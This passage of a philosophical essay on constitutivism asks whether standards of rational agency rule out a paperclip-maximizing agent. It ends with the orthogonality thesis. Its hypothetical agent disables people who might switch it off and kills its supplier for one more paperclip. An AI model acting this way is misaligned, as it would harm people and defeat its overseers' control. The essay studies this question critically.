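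This explains why agents differ from missiles, but not why they should never use up their capacities. A firefighter may ruin his lungs saving a family, though there will always be more fires. The paperclip agent's work never ends either, and it might still do that work best by wearing itself out. Lindeman adds in a note that an agent's capacities may cause their own destruction, because ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse. It seems to follow, oddly, that the paperclip agent could melt itself down completely without falling short, but couldn't trade away half its memory.

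The other assumption is that an agent's relation to other people is relevantly like its relation to its own future. Step 6 relies on it, much as Korsgaard relied on the Platinum Rule. Bukoski objects that the two relations obviously differ, since my future self is me, and that Smith can't dismiss this difference without either giving a reason or assuming that agents ought to be impartial.

Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need such a general claim, because agents depend on one another. I may one day need a stranger's help to think clearly or to get what I want, and I can't know which stranger it will be. To have everything I might need to remain an ideal agent, I must want to help everyone and hinder no one. Helping people only when I could see that I needed them wouldn't be enough, because I might fail to see it.

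People can also use their capacities against an agent. If the paperclip agent leaves the supplier's capacities alone, he might one day repair it or switch it off. Lindeman notices this difficulty in a note and says that Smith has to explain it, perhaps by appealing to the qualification that an agent need only do what it can. But that qualification doesn't determine whether the agent should risk losing a helper or risk keeping an enemy. A prudent agent would probably help some people and disable others.

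In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now compares theories by how robustly an ideal agent would do what it has most reason to do. On Hume's view, an ideal agent could succeed if its desires happened to be compatible with those of other agents, if it was strong enough to dominate them, or if it never met them. Smith thinks this success is too fragile, because others would get in the agent's way if it were a little weaker. His own ideal agents live with other ideal agents, and all of them want to help and not to interfere. If one of them lost these desires, it could still use self-control to act as it should.

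This is a better argument than the appeal to symmetry, because it gives a reason for including other people. But agents can live in harmony without caring about each other. If everyone wanted as many paperclips as possible, nobody would need to dominate anyone, and they could all use self-control to keep making paperclips when they were tempted to do something else. Smith could fairly reply that these agents would protect one another's capacities only while those capacities were useful. That makes them less robust on his measure, but only because he counts an agent's loss of its capacities as a failure even when it had most reason, by its own standard, to give them up.

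Leffler separately objects that, even if we accept Smith's description of an ideal agent, it isn't clear why our reasons should come from a perfect agent rather than one that is good enough. A knife doesn't have to be perfectly sharp to slice a loaf of bread. Or take someone who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne, but prefers spaghetti Bolognese to all three. Her preferences are circular, so she isn't perfectly coherent. But she will always choose the Bolognese, and it is hard to see why her advice about dinner should count for less than a perfectly coherent agent's.

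The paperclip agent could likewise consult an adviser that was coherent enough for every choice it would face but had no desire to help strangers. Leffler concludes that the theory leaves its norms underdetermined until we know how to treat the value of being a good agent. Smith thinks ideal advisers have a special authority because we find out what we have reason to do by deliberating well. Leffler replies that deliberating well enough may be sufficient. Smith could insist that reasons depend on what a perfect agent would want, but then most of the moral content would depend on the difference between a very good agent and a perfect one, much of which is disputed, as we have seen.

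None of this shows that Smith's conclusion is false. In *The Modal Conception of Ideal Rational Agents*, Smith says that Aristotle and Kant both tried and failed to show that ideal rational agents are ethically ideal. His own argument for this claim is more explicit than those of most of his predecessors, so we can see where it introduces concern for other people, which is also where it is weakest.

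### Is there a trade-off?

The more these theories exclude, the easier it is to deny that they hold for every agent. Hardly anyone can imagine an agent with no regard for what makes sense to it, but the aim of intelligibility rules out only a few strange goals. The aim of power would rule out a life devoted to ease, but even human beings probably don't always seek power. Smith's theory would rule out the paperclip agent's single-mindedness, but plenty of people seem to plan and deliberate without any dominant desire to help strangers. Smith claims only that they would have this desire if they were ideal, so a critic has to deny that his ideal is the right one for every agent.

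Tiffany's charge of equivocation fits this pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern always holds, because a thin description of agency may imply more than it explicitly includes.

In a more serious argument for a law, we take any agent that meets a standard and replace its final goal with another throughout its preferences, plans and self-description. If the standard concerns only how these fit together, the new agent will usually meet it too. The proof about expected utility worked this way, and this is roughly why the paperclip agent keeps meeting such standards.

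The replacement doesn't always work for the features that Velleman, Katsafanas and Smith propose, because each feature concerns something specific. A standard of intelligibility counts against wanting never to understand oneself. A standard based on power counts against wanting to avoid all difficulty, and a requirement to protect one's own capacities would count against wanting to lose one's mind. So a standard of agency can exclude a goal, and the trade-off doesn't always hold.

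But the goals that are easiest to exclude are those that work against the agent's own agency. Making paperclips and harming other people don't, so to exclude these goals, a theory needs an argument that takes us from one agent's capacities to everybody's. Korsgaard tried to provide this argument with public reasons, Gewirth with the idea of a justified claim, and Smith with the similarity between other people and one's later self. All three attempts fail at about the same point, so that is the first place to check in any new attempt, though a new one could still succeed.

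Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, argues that agency does have a nature, but that it is essentially contested, as the nature of art is. If so, we have no settled list of agents against which to check whether a proposed feature belongs to all of them. Walden thinks this undermines traditional forms of constitutivism. It also makes it harder to prove, as a general law, that every rich account of agency leaves some agents out.

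### Assumptions about disability

Our idea of a good agent might also be wrong because of where we got it. In *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism* (2026), Paakkunainen discusses theories that base standards of excellence and defect for agents, or for human agents, on the nature of their agency. Smith's view, which compares agents with toasters and burglars, seems to be one of these theories. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) even argues that constitutivism as a whole collapses into a form of Aristotelianism, the tradition of judging living things by the kind of thing they are.

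Paakkunainen points out that negative assumptions about disability are common in our culture, and that disabilities are often invisible to other people. Both can distort our judgement of what capacities agents have and what counts as a defect. As a result, philosophers may not consider whether some disabled ways of being an agent are compatible with being an excellent one. Paakkunainen develops the challenge in detail for ADHD, a condition that affects attention and impulse control.

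Korsgaard's example of Jeremy, the student who never got round to revising, shows how this might happen. Many people with ADHD will have had evenings like his. Korsgaard presents his evening as a failure to be unified, and most readers probably accept this without asking what else might be true of him. Perhaps he will work on a problem for ten hours without a break once it interests him, and gets to his exams because a friend sends him reminders. He may be a defective agent who has found ways to cope, or he may organise his agency differently from Korsgaard. We can't tell which from one bad evening, and if a theory counts steady attention as part of good agency, it classes him as defective before anyone has examined how he acts the rest of the time.

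The theories of Velleman and Smith can allow for some of this. People with ADHD can understand themselves very well and may expect to change their plans. Smith thinks an ideal agent needs self-control, but he says the mechanisms may differ from person to person. He gives the example of an agent who pinches himself to get back on track, and a friend's reminder is at least as good a mechanism. If Smith required the agent to manage without help, he would need to explain why, especially since Lindeman's defence of his theory emphasises how much agents depend on each other.

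This challenges what we can claim to know. It doesn't show that agency has no standards of excellence, or that nothing can go wrong with a person's attention. Paakkunainen thinks that philosophers may be able to avoid the distortions, but only by seriously examining both their assumptions about disability and particular disabled ways of being an agent. The challenge is greatest for rich accounts, because each capacity they require of a good agent could bring in another unexamined assumption. An account that requires only taking the means to one's ends leaves less room for such assumptions, though we might still mistake an unusual way of doing something for a failure to do it.

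Paakkunainen also asks whether there are several forms of agency. If each has its own excellences, then however fully a constitutivist described one form, the standards she derived would apply only to agents of that form. To criticise the paperclip agent, she would have to show that it shares our form of agency, since it might instead be an excellent agent of another form.

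## If agency alone supplies no content, can social life or a different view of form supply it?

Some philosophers accept that nobody can derive a morality from the bare nature of agency, but don't think this ruins the project. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2023) argues that most people have misunderstood its purpose. He is writing about constructivism, the view that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own practical point of view. Kantian constructivists try to use only what all agents' points of view share, so their theories overlap with constitutivism.

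On the usual account, philosophers who tried to derive aims from the nature of agency wanted a universal morality without mysterious moral facts. Samuel thinks they mainly wanted to explain why reasons have a grip on us. Suppose it were simply a fact that you ought to wear green on Thursdays, but this fact couldn't move you, had no bearing on your other concerns and was impossible to discover. It would be hard to see what it had to do with you. A theory could avoid this problem without showing that all agents have the same reasons, so the content of those reasons could come from something other than agency.

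### What an agent already values

Sharon Street's Humean constructivism holds that a person's reasons follow from that person's own values. On this view, the nature of valuing determines what follows from those values, but not which values to hold. For example, a man who says he values learning the cello but knowingly refuses ever to pick one up is either making a mistake by his own standards or doesn't really value it. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes Street as saying that the content of an agent's reasons depends on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points".

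Street thinks valuing has more structure than wanting. Someone can just want a doughnut, but valuing usually involves seeing one thing as counting in favour of another. If a friend lent you her car two months ago, you may see that as a reason to do her a favour now. Because of this structure, people can be wrong about their reasons. A man who prides himself on his loyalty might refuse a friend a favour because he has forgotten that she lent him her car, and he would then be mistaken by the standard of his own values.

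The drawback of Street's view is that what you have reason to do depends on the values you start with. Two people with different values could both reason perfectly and end up with opposed reasons, and neither would be mistaken. Street accepts this even about Gibbard's coherent Caligula. Most people start with similar values, so most of us have reason to look after our children and avoid pain. But on her view this agreement comes from our shared nature and history, and someone without these concerns wouldn't be making an error.

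This implication may be less troubling than it sounds. Caligula's neighbours also have values, which give them strong reasons to lock him up, even though they can't truthfully tell him that he has overlooked a reason to stop.

The paperclip agent starts out valuing paperclips, so it has reason to make them whether or not it has ever met anyone else. In a community that valued only paperclips, every member would have the same reason, and none would have reason to object. We could object, but only from our own starting points.

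Street allows one judgement about reasons to be true from every point of view, namely constructivism itself. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this exception is inconsistent with her constructivism about reasons for belief. Even if she can keep the exception, it doesn't rule out any goals, since the paperclip agent could accept constructivism and go on making paperclips.

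### Demands and equal dignity

Samuel thinks that theories like Korsgaard's also have trouble explaining what we owe to each other. Suppose a woman promises herself that she will smile at strangers more often, but one morning she walks past a man without smiling. She has broken her promise, but she hasn't wronged him, because she made the promise to herself, not to him. If she had borrowed his umbrella and kept it, she would have wronged *him*. Samuel suspects that Korsgaard makes returning the umbrella too much like keeping the promise to smile, because she traces all our obligations back to each agent's need to constitute itself.

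Samuel discusses a related objection by Tarasenko-Struc, that on Korsgaard's view other people can obligate us only because we give them that authority. He compares this to a president who appoints an official to oversee him. If the president can withdraw the official's authority whenever he dislikes an order, he isn't really answerable to anyone.

Stephen Darwall tries to avoid this problem by starting with two people instead of one. Dall’Agnol (2006), in *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, interviewed him about the theory. We take up the second-person standpoint, in Darwall's sense, when we address claims or demands to each other. For example, a woman on a crowded train tells a man to take his bag off the seat. She could have moved the bag herself, but she made a demand, and Darwall thinks that in doing so she presupposes that:

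- she has the authority to demand this of him,
- her demand gives him a reason he wouldn't have had without that authority, and
- he is accountable to her for what he does about it.

To hold the man accountable, the woman must think that he can recognise a legitimate demand and act on it. According to Darwall, this ability to take part in relations of mutual accountability is also the source of her own authority. Everyone who has the ability therefore has the same basic authority to make demands, and Darwall takes this equal authority to be the dignity of persons.

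He draws on the German philosopher J. G. Fichte, who thought that we become agents through a summons from somebody else. If that is right, no agent can stand entirely outside relations with others. And if these relations commit us to equal dignity, morality has a good deal of content from the start.

Darwall imagines someone who scrupulously avoids injuring people and breaking promises but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. According to Darwall, this person doesn't yet acknowledge the dignity of persons.

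However, people can deal with each other without making demands in Darwall's sense. They can bargain, threaten, flatter or pass on information. A slaveholder might treat his neighbours as equals and control his slaves with a whip. Darwall could reply that the slaveholder probably also blames his slaves when they disobey, and so holds them accountable while denying that they can hold him accountable. That is a fair criticism of a man who blames his slaves, but it wouldn't apply to one who relied only on the whip. Agents therefore seem able to avoid the forms of interaction that require equal respect.

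In *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends*, Bachman (2018) tries to ground morality in acting together, arguing that the moral law is a constitutive principle of shared agency. He admits in the preface that his view doesn't fully capture the objectivity of morality, though he is optimistic about later versions. An obvious problem for any such view is that no one is required to act together with everyone else.

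A paperclip agent that had never depended on anyone could get its wire by making offers and threats. It might say "You owe me a delivery" because people who hear this often deliver, but it wouldn't have to believe that either had any authority over the other.

The members of a community that valued only paperclips might not need to make demands on each other. If one told another that its furnace was wasting steel, the other would repair the furnace because that would lead to more paperclips. Human beings need to make claims on each other partly because they want different things. If the members did hold each other accountable, and Darwall is right about what that presupposes, they would have to respect everyone capable of answering a demand, including their human neighbours. His argument would then constrain them a great deal, but only because they had adopted a practice they could have done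 without.

Equal authority also leaves open what equals may demand. Dall'Agnol asked whether people who respected each other could agree that everyone should just maximise their own interests. Darwall answered that if they had to choose without knowing about anyone's special advantages, they couldn't sensibly leave themselves at each other's mercy, given normal human needs and vulnerabilities. This is a good answer about human beings, but it relies on needs that members of the paperclip community don't share. They wouldn't mind being at the mercy of others who would melt them down only when that led to more paperclips.

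### Recognition and ways of life

Samuel sympathises with Darwall's project but doesn't think we can deduce equal dignity from the social nature of agency. He contrasts deductive theories, on which norms follow from what agency is, with developmental ones, on which agency acquires content by developing into particular ways of being an agent. For example, the human capacity for language helps explain why someone speaks English. The same capacity would have developed into Spanish or Mandarin in other circumstances, and nobody speaks language in general.

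He combines this contrast with the question of whether agency is individual or social:

| | Individual agency | Social agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Content deduced from agency** | Kantian (Korsgaard) | Fichtean (Darwall) |
| **Content developed in history** | Humean (Street) | Hegelian (Samuel) |

He admits that putting Street in the bottom row is controversial, since she doesn't draw this contrast herself. He puts her there because, on her view, agents get the content of their reasons from their particular histories.

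On Samuel's own view, being an agent involves mutual recognition, which he explains with the example of holy things. Suppose a believer sees another believer, whose judgement about what is holy she trusts, handling an unfamiliar bowl with great care. She will suspect that the bowl is holy and that she had missed it. She may still decide that he is wrong, but if his behaviour didn't make her wonder at all, she didn't really regard him as an authority.

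Recognition also has to be mutual, which takes more than two people recognising each other. Samuel describes spotting a friend who seems to be looking through a restaurant window. She has in fact noticed him in the reflection, but can't tell that he is looking at her. They recognise each other, but neither knows that the other recognises them. For Samuel, mutual recognition is more like two friends watching a sunset together, where being together is part of the experience for both.

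He thinks we learn to step back from our inclinations when someone whose judgement we recognise, and who recognises ours, disagrees with us.

Mutual recognition doesn't determine what anyone should do until it takes a definite form. Samuel's example is a courtroom, where witnesses may report what they saw but may not repeat hearsay. A man who wandered in from the street and described relevant events from the witness stand wouldn't have testified, because nobody there recognised him as a witness. Being a friend, a colleague or a citizen also comes with duties, though they are less explicit. Samuel thinks that even being a person is a kind of membership, in a community that has formed gradually and is still incomplete. Korsgaard thought that we must value our humanity in order to have any narrower identity, whereas Samuel thinks that the narrower identities came first.

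Walden helps explain how such norms can be contingent without being a matter of taste. He describes Igor, who lives in an honour culture and challenges someone to a duel for insulting him. When Igor visits a museum, he joins the queue and never seriously considers walking past it. Walden compares the norms behind these actions to grammar. English grammar isn't a feature of language as such, but an English speaker can't change it just by wanting to. He argues that such features of agents can help determine which of their judgements about reasons are correct.

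This seems plausible about queues but is less comforting about duels, because Igor has absorbed both norms from the people around him in much the same way. If a way of life can give people reasons, we must either be able to tell the good reasons from the bad or be willing to accept both.

On Samuel's view, people who feel at home in their society can criticise it by its own standards, and this is often enough. If a country declares all its citizens equal but doesn't let women vote, its critics can appeal to that declaration. But Samuel admits that those who find the whole order oppressive can't appeal to a standpoint outside it, and he thinks the promise of such a standpoint is an illusion. He grants that their alienation is a real problem, but writes that "The solution, I fear, is not more metaethics." He also mentions early American Jesuits who baptised people they had enslaved, recognising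 them as human without seeing any need to free them. Samuel doesn't expect mutual recognition alone to rule out such injustice.

So Samuel's view has much the same drawback as Street's, except that reasons now depend on a community's starting point as well as an individual's. This may be an improvement, because a community has more resources for correcting its members than an individual has for correcting himself. But it doesn't give us a reason that every community must accept.

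Samuel says that agency needs recognition in order to arise, not from moment to moment, so a hermit who learned to reflect among other people isn't a counterexample. A harder case is a paperclip agent that came into existence already able to question its impulses. Samuel has to say that this is impossible. He might be right about how human beings acquire the ability, but it doesn't follow that nothing could have it from the start, and he says he doesn't have space to argue for the social theory. He does argue that an instrument that gave faulty readings couldn't teach us to reflect on our own judgement. But engineers learn to doubt their judgement from collapsed bridges as well as from colleagues, and it isn't obvious why an agent couldn't learn this from such failures alone.

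The paperclip community fits the theory easily. Its members recognise each other as authorities on what leads to paperclips, so if one of them starts guarding a heap of red soil, the others will suspect that it contains iron. They might have inspectors and a court to allocate mines, and the many duties of these roles would all serve paperclip production. A member who came to prefer staples could not appeal to any of the community's standards for support.

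Samuel could respond that the members can't really recognise each other unless they value each other for their own sake. But he chose not to make recognition of people's humanity a condition of agency, partly because he thought this would build too much into agency. He could also hope that the community would eventually make laws with its human neighbours and come to regard them as persons. But the community might instead turn them into wire, and nothing in the nature of recognition determines which.

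### Freedom as the aim of the will

Samuel says he isn't trying to get Hegel right. Stein (2014) argues in *Hegel and Kant on rational willing* that critics and supporters both misrepresent Hegel when they say the will gets its content from outside itself, whether from history, social context or recognition. If Stein is right, a Hegelian should look for the content in the will itself.

A recent Hegelian version of constitutivism tries to supply content by making freedom the aim of action. It faces the familiar choice between an aim too rich for every agent to have and one too thin to yield norms. The problem with a thin aim is called the *vagueness challenge*.

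The theory applies only to agents with a certain kind of will, so it avoids claiming too much about every agent. A cat that tricks its owners into feeding it twice does nothing immoral, because it lacks such a will. This will has two sides: the ability to step back from any desire, and the agent's particular desires. An agent with only the ability to step back would have nothing to decide about. An agent with only particular desires would just be someone who wants apples at one moment and someone who wants coffee at the next. An agent wills by considering its desires and choosing which to act on, and freedom at this level consists only in doing this.

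Every action then expresses both that the agent is free and how it understands its freedom. An action succeeds to the extent that this understanding matches the agent's actual freedom. By acting and paying attention to the results, a good agent gradually learns what its freedom is and what that freedom requires.

This counts against some conduct. A man who loses his temper and says "That's just how I am" treats himself as less free than he is. But the vagueness challenge concerns which norms follow for people who have thought about what they are doing. If freedom means acting on desires one has considered, a careful poisoner is as free as a careful doctor. On the Hegelian account, a good action must also have a universally valuable content. But that content is again freedom, so no particular duty follows.

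Defenders of the theory can reasonably say that freedom is a measure of action, so we shouldn't expect it to supply a list of duties. But a measure still needs marks, as a tape measure does even though it doesn't determine how long a table should be. To meet the vagueness challenge, defenders still have to show which considered choices fall short.

The argument for using freedom as the measure also has a gap. People have to be free in order to act intentionally, but a condition of doing something isn't always a standard for doing it well. For example, pianists need hands to play a sonata, but nobody judges the sonata by how fully it expresses their hands.

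The paperclip agent can step back from an impulse, compare its options and choose, and it knows that it can. It has this kind of will whether or not anyone has recognised it, and so does every member of the paperclip community. A Hegelian might object that they misunderstand their freedom if they value it only as a way to get paperclips. This objection would make the theory much less vague, but the Hegelian would need to show that freedom is worth having for its own sake, and then that the freedom of outsiders matters too.

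### Was form ever supposed to produce ends?

Perhaps constitutivists should not be looking for missing content at all. In *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy*, Tenenbaum (2019) defends the view that the basic principles of practical reason are formal. He thinks that appeals to the inescapability of agency answer some versions of Enoch's objection but leave constitutivists unable to explain how the norms of agency relate to the particular ends people pursue.

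Suppose a woman visits her brother in hospital because she loves him. A philosopher tells her that in everything she does she is also aiming at unity, or at power. Even if she can't avoid having this aim, she may wonder what it has to do with her brother. It seems to be a second concern, competing for her attention with her love for him.

On Tenenbaum's reading of Kant, the moral principle is the form that any pursuit of ends takes when reason guides it, not a further end of this sort. It is therefore already present in the woman's concern for her brother, and nobody should expect to derive the visit from it. Tenenbaum concludes that constitutivism is best understood as a consequence of this formalism. The principle's binding force doesn't come from helping us achieve some aim that all agents happen to share.

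The form of willing may be comparable to a rule of logic. If it is raining, and the match is off whenever it rains, then the match is off. The rule that allows this inference isn't another belief about the weather, and we can't work out from logic alone whether to take an umbrella. It would be silly to call logic empty for that reason, and it may be equally silly to object that no final goal follows from the form of willing.

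This is a good answer to the charge that formal principles are empty as a source of goals, but not to the charge that they are empty as a filter. Forms can exclude things, as logic rules out believing that the match is both on and off. A formalist who wants moral results still has to say which ends the form of willing rules out.

Tenenbaum cites a remark of Kant's that might help. Kant says that what we call good must be something that every reasonable being would judge to be worth desiring. If people who pursue an end take it to be good in this sense, they implicitly claim that everyone should agree with them. This is a real demand, and it would embarrass a man who thought his own comfort was good but saw no reason for anybody else to think so. (Setiya would deny that acting for a reason involves any such judgement.)

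The paperclip agent could meet the demand by judging that every reasonable being ought to want paperclips. An agent that had never met anyone could make the same judgement, and in a community of paperclip agents everybody would agree with it. We think they are wrong, but nothing in the form of their judgement shows it. When two theories of the tides are equally consistent, we can observe the tides to see which is right. The formalist needs a similar test for judgements about what we ought to want. That test can't be what people happen to want, because Kant held that principles based on an object of desire can never be laws.

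A Kantian might say that the form itself includes respect for reason. An agent that pursues an end because it judges the end to be good relies on the authority of its own reason, and it can't consistently deny the same authority to everyone else's. This would rule out turning people into wire. But the agent might trust its own judgement only because it is usually right, and it could trust other people's judgement whenever they were likely to be right. It could then ask its supplier's advice about steel and still kill him by melting down his van while he was in it.

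## Could a paperclip-maximizing agent meet every standard at once?

So far, the paperclip agent has had to meet only one standard at a time, and it sometimes had to change a little to do so. The universal law test ruled out lying promises, and Katsafanas's standard required the agent to care about difficulty. These changes might conflict, so an agent that can meet each standard separately might still be unable to meet them all at once, just as a student who is free to take any course can't take two that meet at the same time.

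### Combining the standards

Making as many paperclips as possible seems to conflict with looking for resistance, since the easiest plan is often the most productive. An obvious compromise is for the agent to pick the plan that yields the most paperclips and, if two plans yield the same number, to pick the harder one.

But this agent violates continuity, one of the four axioms of expected utility. It prefers making ten paperclips the hard way to making ten the easy way, and prefers either to making nine the hard way. Continuity therefore requires it to give up a certain ten made the easy way for a gamble that yields ten made the hard way, with a small enough chance of yielding nine instead. It never will, because any chance of nine lowers the expected number of paperclips. It gives absolute priority to the number of paperclips, much as the scrupulous doctor gave absolute priority to her patient's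 life.

A different compromise works, because paperclips come in whole numbers. Let the agent score an outcome as the number of paperclips plus a fraction for difficulty, which is always less than one. If the fraction for a hard plan is 0.5, the three outcomes score 10.5, 10 and 9.5. One more paperclip for certain still outweighs any amount of difficulty. But the agent will now try the hard plan if it has a better than even chance of getting all ten, so continuity holds. The other axioms hold too, as they do for anything that compares gambles by expected score. (To cope with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes, the agent can turn each score s into s/(s + 1,000).)

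Katsafanas could answer that an agent fully succeeds only if it meets as much resistance as it can. But then a surgeon would have to choose the hardest operation that might work, and hardly anyone who wanted something besides difficulty could fully succeed.

The agent would also violate continuity if it regarded a lying promise as worse than any shortage of paperclips. It can avoid this by excluding lying promises from its options before it compares the rest. The axioms concern how an agent ranks gambles, not which ones it may take. A chess player likewise excludes diagonal rook moves without ranking them below the legal ones. The agent can follow this rule without valuing honesty as an end, and it wouldn't give up a single paperclip to stop somebody else from lying.

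If Velleman insisted that agents must want self-understanding for its own sake, the agent could divide its fraction between self-understanding and difficulty.

Smith's standard is harder for any agent to combine with the others, not just the paperclip agent. His ideal agent acts on its other desires only when doing so is compatible with helping people and not interfering with them. If this priority also holds under risk, an ideal agent wouldn't accept even the slightest chance of damaging someone's capacities in order to cook dinner. That would violate continuity, so no agent could satisfy both continuity and Smith's standard.

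If we leave Smith aside for now, the resulting agent pays for its wire and makes only promises it means to keep. It dredges scrap from the seabed when doing so doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it can make. It acts on a principle that covers every occasion, and it can state that principle. Strictly speaking, paperclips are no longer its only final goal, because it also cares a little about difficulty and perhaps self-understanding. But it would still kill its supplier by melting down his van with him inside if that would safely yield one more paperclip.

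### What counts as a paperclip?

Perhaps the goal is too vague for a coherent agent to pursue. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether paperclips include staples, things too flimsy to hold paper, or things only 20 nanometres long. An agent that tries to make as many paperclips as possible needs answers, and nobody could program all of them in advance. Petersen thinks the agent would have to work them out by making its beliefs and goals fit together as well as possible.

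Petersen then argues that this search for coherence would lead the agent to ethics. The agent wants its later versions to carry on its project, so it should see itself as carrying on its designers' project, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers were also carrying on other people's projects. Since no sharp lines separate these projects, the agent would end up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's, and he thinks such reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

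This is one of the few attempts to derive moral content from the paperclip goal itself. But wanting my successors to share my goals doesn't commit me to sharing my predecessors'. A man who inherits his father's bakery may know exactly why his father opened it, turn it into a bar, and hope that his daughter keeps the bar. Coherence requires the agent to settle what a paperclip is, but any precise definition would do.

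Petersen makes an exception for simple goals that need no learning. If someone could specify the paperclips' alloy, shape and range of sizes in advance, his argument wouldn't apply, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. We can suppose that the agent in the test case has such a specification.

### The results

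In the table, "not met" means that the agent falls short of a standard that applies to every agent only if we accept the further premise in the last column.

| Standard | Result | Change or further premise |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the means to one's ends | Met | None |
| The four axioms of consistent preference | Met | None |
| Dominance principles for infinite gambles | Met with a change | The score has an upper limit |
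| Universal law | Met with a change | No lying promises |
| Unity under a universal principle | Met | None |
| Being intelligible to oneself | Met | None, unless self-understanding has to be a final goal |
| Seeking resistance | Met with a change | Prefers the harder of two equally productive plans |
| Following one's own values (Street) | Met | None |
| Acting on considered desires (Hegelian freedom) | Met | None |
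| Humanity as an end | Not met | An agent must value its own reason for its own sake, and so everyone's |
| Public reasons (Korsgaard) | Not met | Other people's reasons are also reasons for the agent |
| Generic rights (Gewirth) | Not met | An agent's needs justify a claim on others |
| Helping and not interfering (Smith) | Not met | Other people's capacities matter as one's own future ones do |
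| Equal authority (Darwall) | Not met | An agent can't deal with others without making demands |

A paperclip-maximizing agent can meet the first nine standards together, and so can an otherwise identical agent that maximizes staples. The last five would all restrain the paperclip maximizer, but each relies on a premise it can reject while still meeting the first nine.

### Saying that it isn't an agent

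A constitutivist could reply that anything that fails the last five standards isn't an agent, but it would still go on planning as before, as we saw with Tiffany's dilemma. Yudkowsky makes the same point about philosophers who define intelligence to include having reasonable ends. A machine that can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, can do so whether or not we call it intelligent.

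The reply also weakens the constitutivist's position. She wanted to show that anything that acts has reason to treat others decently. If the paperclip agent doesn't act, her theory gives it no reason to spare its supplier and no standard by which it does wrong, so she could no more criticise it than a flood. But unlike a flood, the agent would consider an offer and, like Leffler's sophisticated shmagents, would have considerations that play the same role for it that reasons play for us.

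Whether a paperclip maximizer is an agent could still matter for how we treat it. Perhaps it makes no sense to resent or punish something that isn't an agent. But that wouldn't show that the maximizer was making a mistake.

The reply would be much stronger if the missing feature affected what the paperclip maximizer could do. Suppose someone showed that anything that doesn't value other people gradually becomes unable to learn from evidence or keep to a plan. Then the paperclip maximizer couldn't be as capable as described. But showing this would require evidence about how minds work.

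### Seeing paperclips as good

Some philosophers hold that we can pursue only what we see as good, a view known as the *guise of the good*. Someone who accepts it might add that nobody could see a heap of paperclips as good in itself, and conclude that nothing could have paperclips as its final goal.

Whether the agent sees paperclips as good depends on what seeing something as good involves. If it only means treating the thing as worth some trouble, the agent does. If it means judging that every reasonable being should value the thing, Setiya would deny that the agent has to make that judgment to pursue paperclips. Yudkowsky goes further and describes a paperclip maximizer that considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. It never considers whether paperclips are better than people, so it doesn't disagree with us about what is valuable.

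Even if the agent has to judge that making paperclips is good, it could judge wrongly. People have sincerely thought it good to avenge an insult, or to own every stamp that a small country ever issued. We may be baffled if the agent can't explain what is good about paperclips, but most of us also run out of answers when asked what is good about pleasure. We find pleasure easier to understand because we like it, but that doesn't show that the agent is failing to make a judgement.

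The argument is stronger if we assume the agent is well informed. Suppose it can pursue paperclips only while it believes they are good, that this belief is false, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover this. Such an agent would then stop pursuing paperclips, so intelligence would limit what an agent can want. But calling the belief false assumes that some things are good regardless of what anyone wants, and constitutivists hoped to do without such facts.

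### From describing an agent to showing that it could exist

Describing an agent in detail doesn't show that it is possible. We can describe someone who divides any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can do this. The scoring rule shows only that the agent's preferences are consistent with each other, not that anything could have those preferences along with true beliefs, long-range plans and a habit of reviewing its own conduct.

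The orthogonality thesis is roughly that a paperclip-maximizing agent could meet every standard at once. Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" for skill at predicting, planning and choosing means. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not that they would be easy to build.

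Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form says that for any goal that isn't too hard to work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing the goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. He asks us to imagine that aliens pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many, and we wouldn't forget to eat. So a mind that wanted the paperclips themselves, rather than the money, could reason the same way.

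This is a good argument that planning to make paperclips requires no delusions, but it is weaker as an argument about whole minds. The people in the example learned to plan while they cared about food, friends and their parents' approval. They can now use that ability to make paperclips, but it doesn't follow that a mind could have acquired it while caring only about paperclips.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis that excludes goals too complex to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He starts from AIXI, a mathematical formula for an ideal agent that works for any goal that can be written as a score. No real computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong suggests that if such an agent existed, it could try to design a smaller agent to pursue its goal in our world, and that if it could succeed, the smaller agent is possible.

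Armstrong then argues that someone who denies the thesis must believe, for some goal, that no efficient agent with that goal could exist, that a society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no kind of training or evolution could produce one. He thinks these claims are extraordinarily strong.

These consequences are strong, but as Armstrong acknowledges, they all follow from the first. Every impossibility has consequences like these. A society with a million years to spare couldn't trisect every angle with a compass and ruler either, and this gives us no reason to doubt the proof. Armstrong has better support in the fact that nobody has produced a comparable proof about paperclips, while the formulas show that at least some ways of pursuing a goal work equally well for any goal. But as Yudkowsky points out, the simplest of these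 formulas leave out self-reflection, so by themselves they don't settle what reflection might do to a goal. That question matters here because the paperclip agent reviews its own conduct.

### Possible minds and rational goals

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds can exist, while the emptiness objection concerns whether the standards of agency count against what those minds want. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to imply that an agent could want anything.

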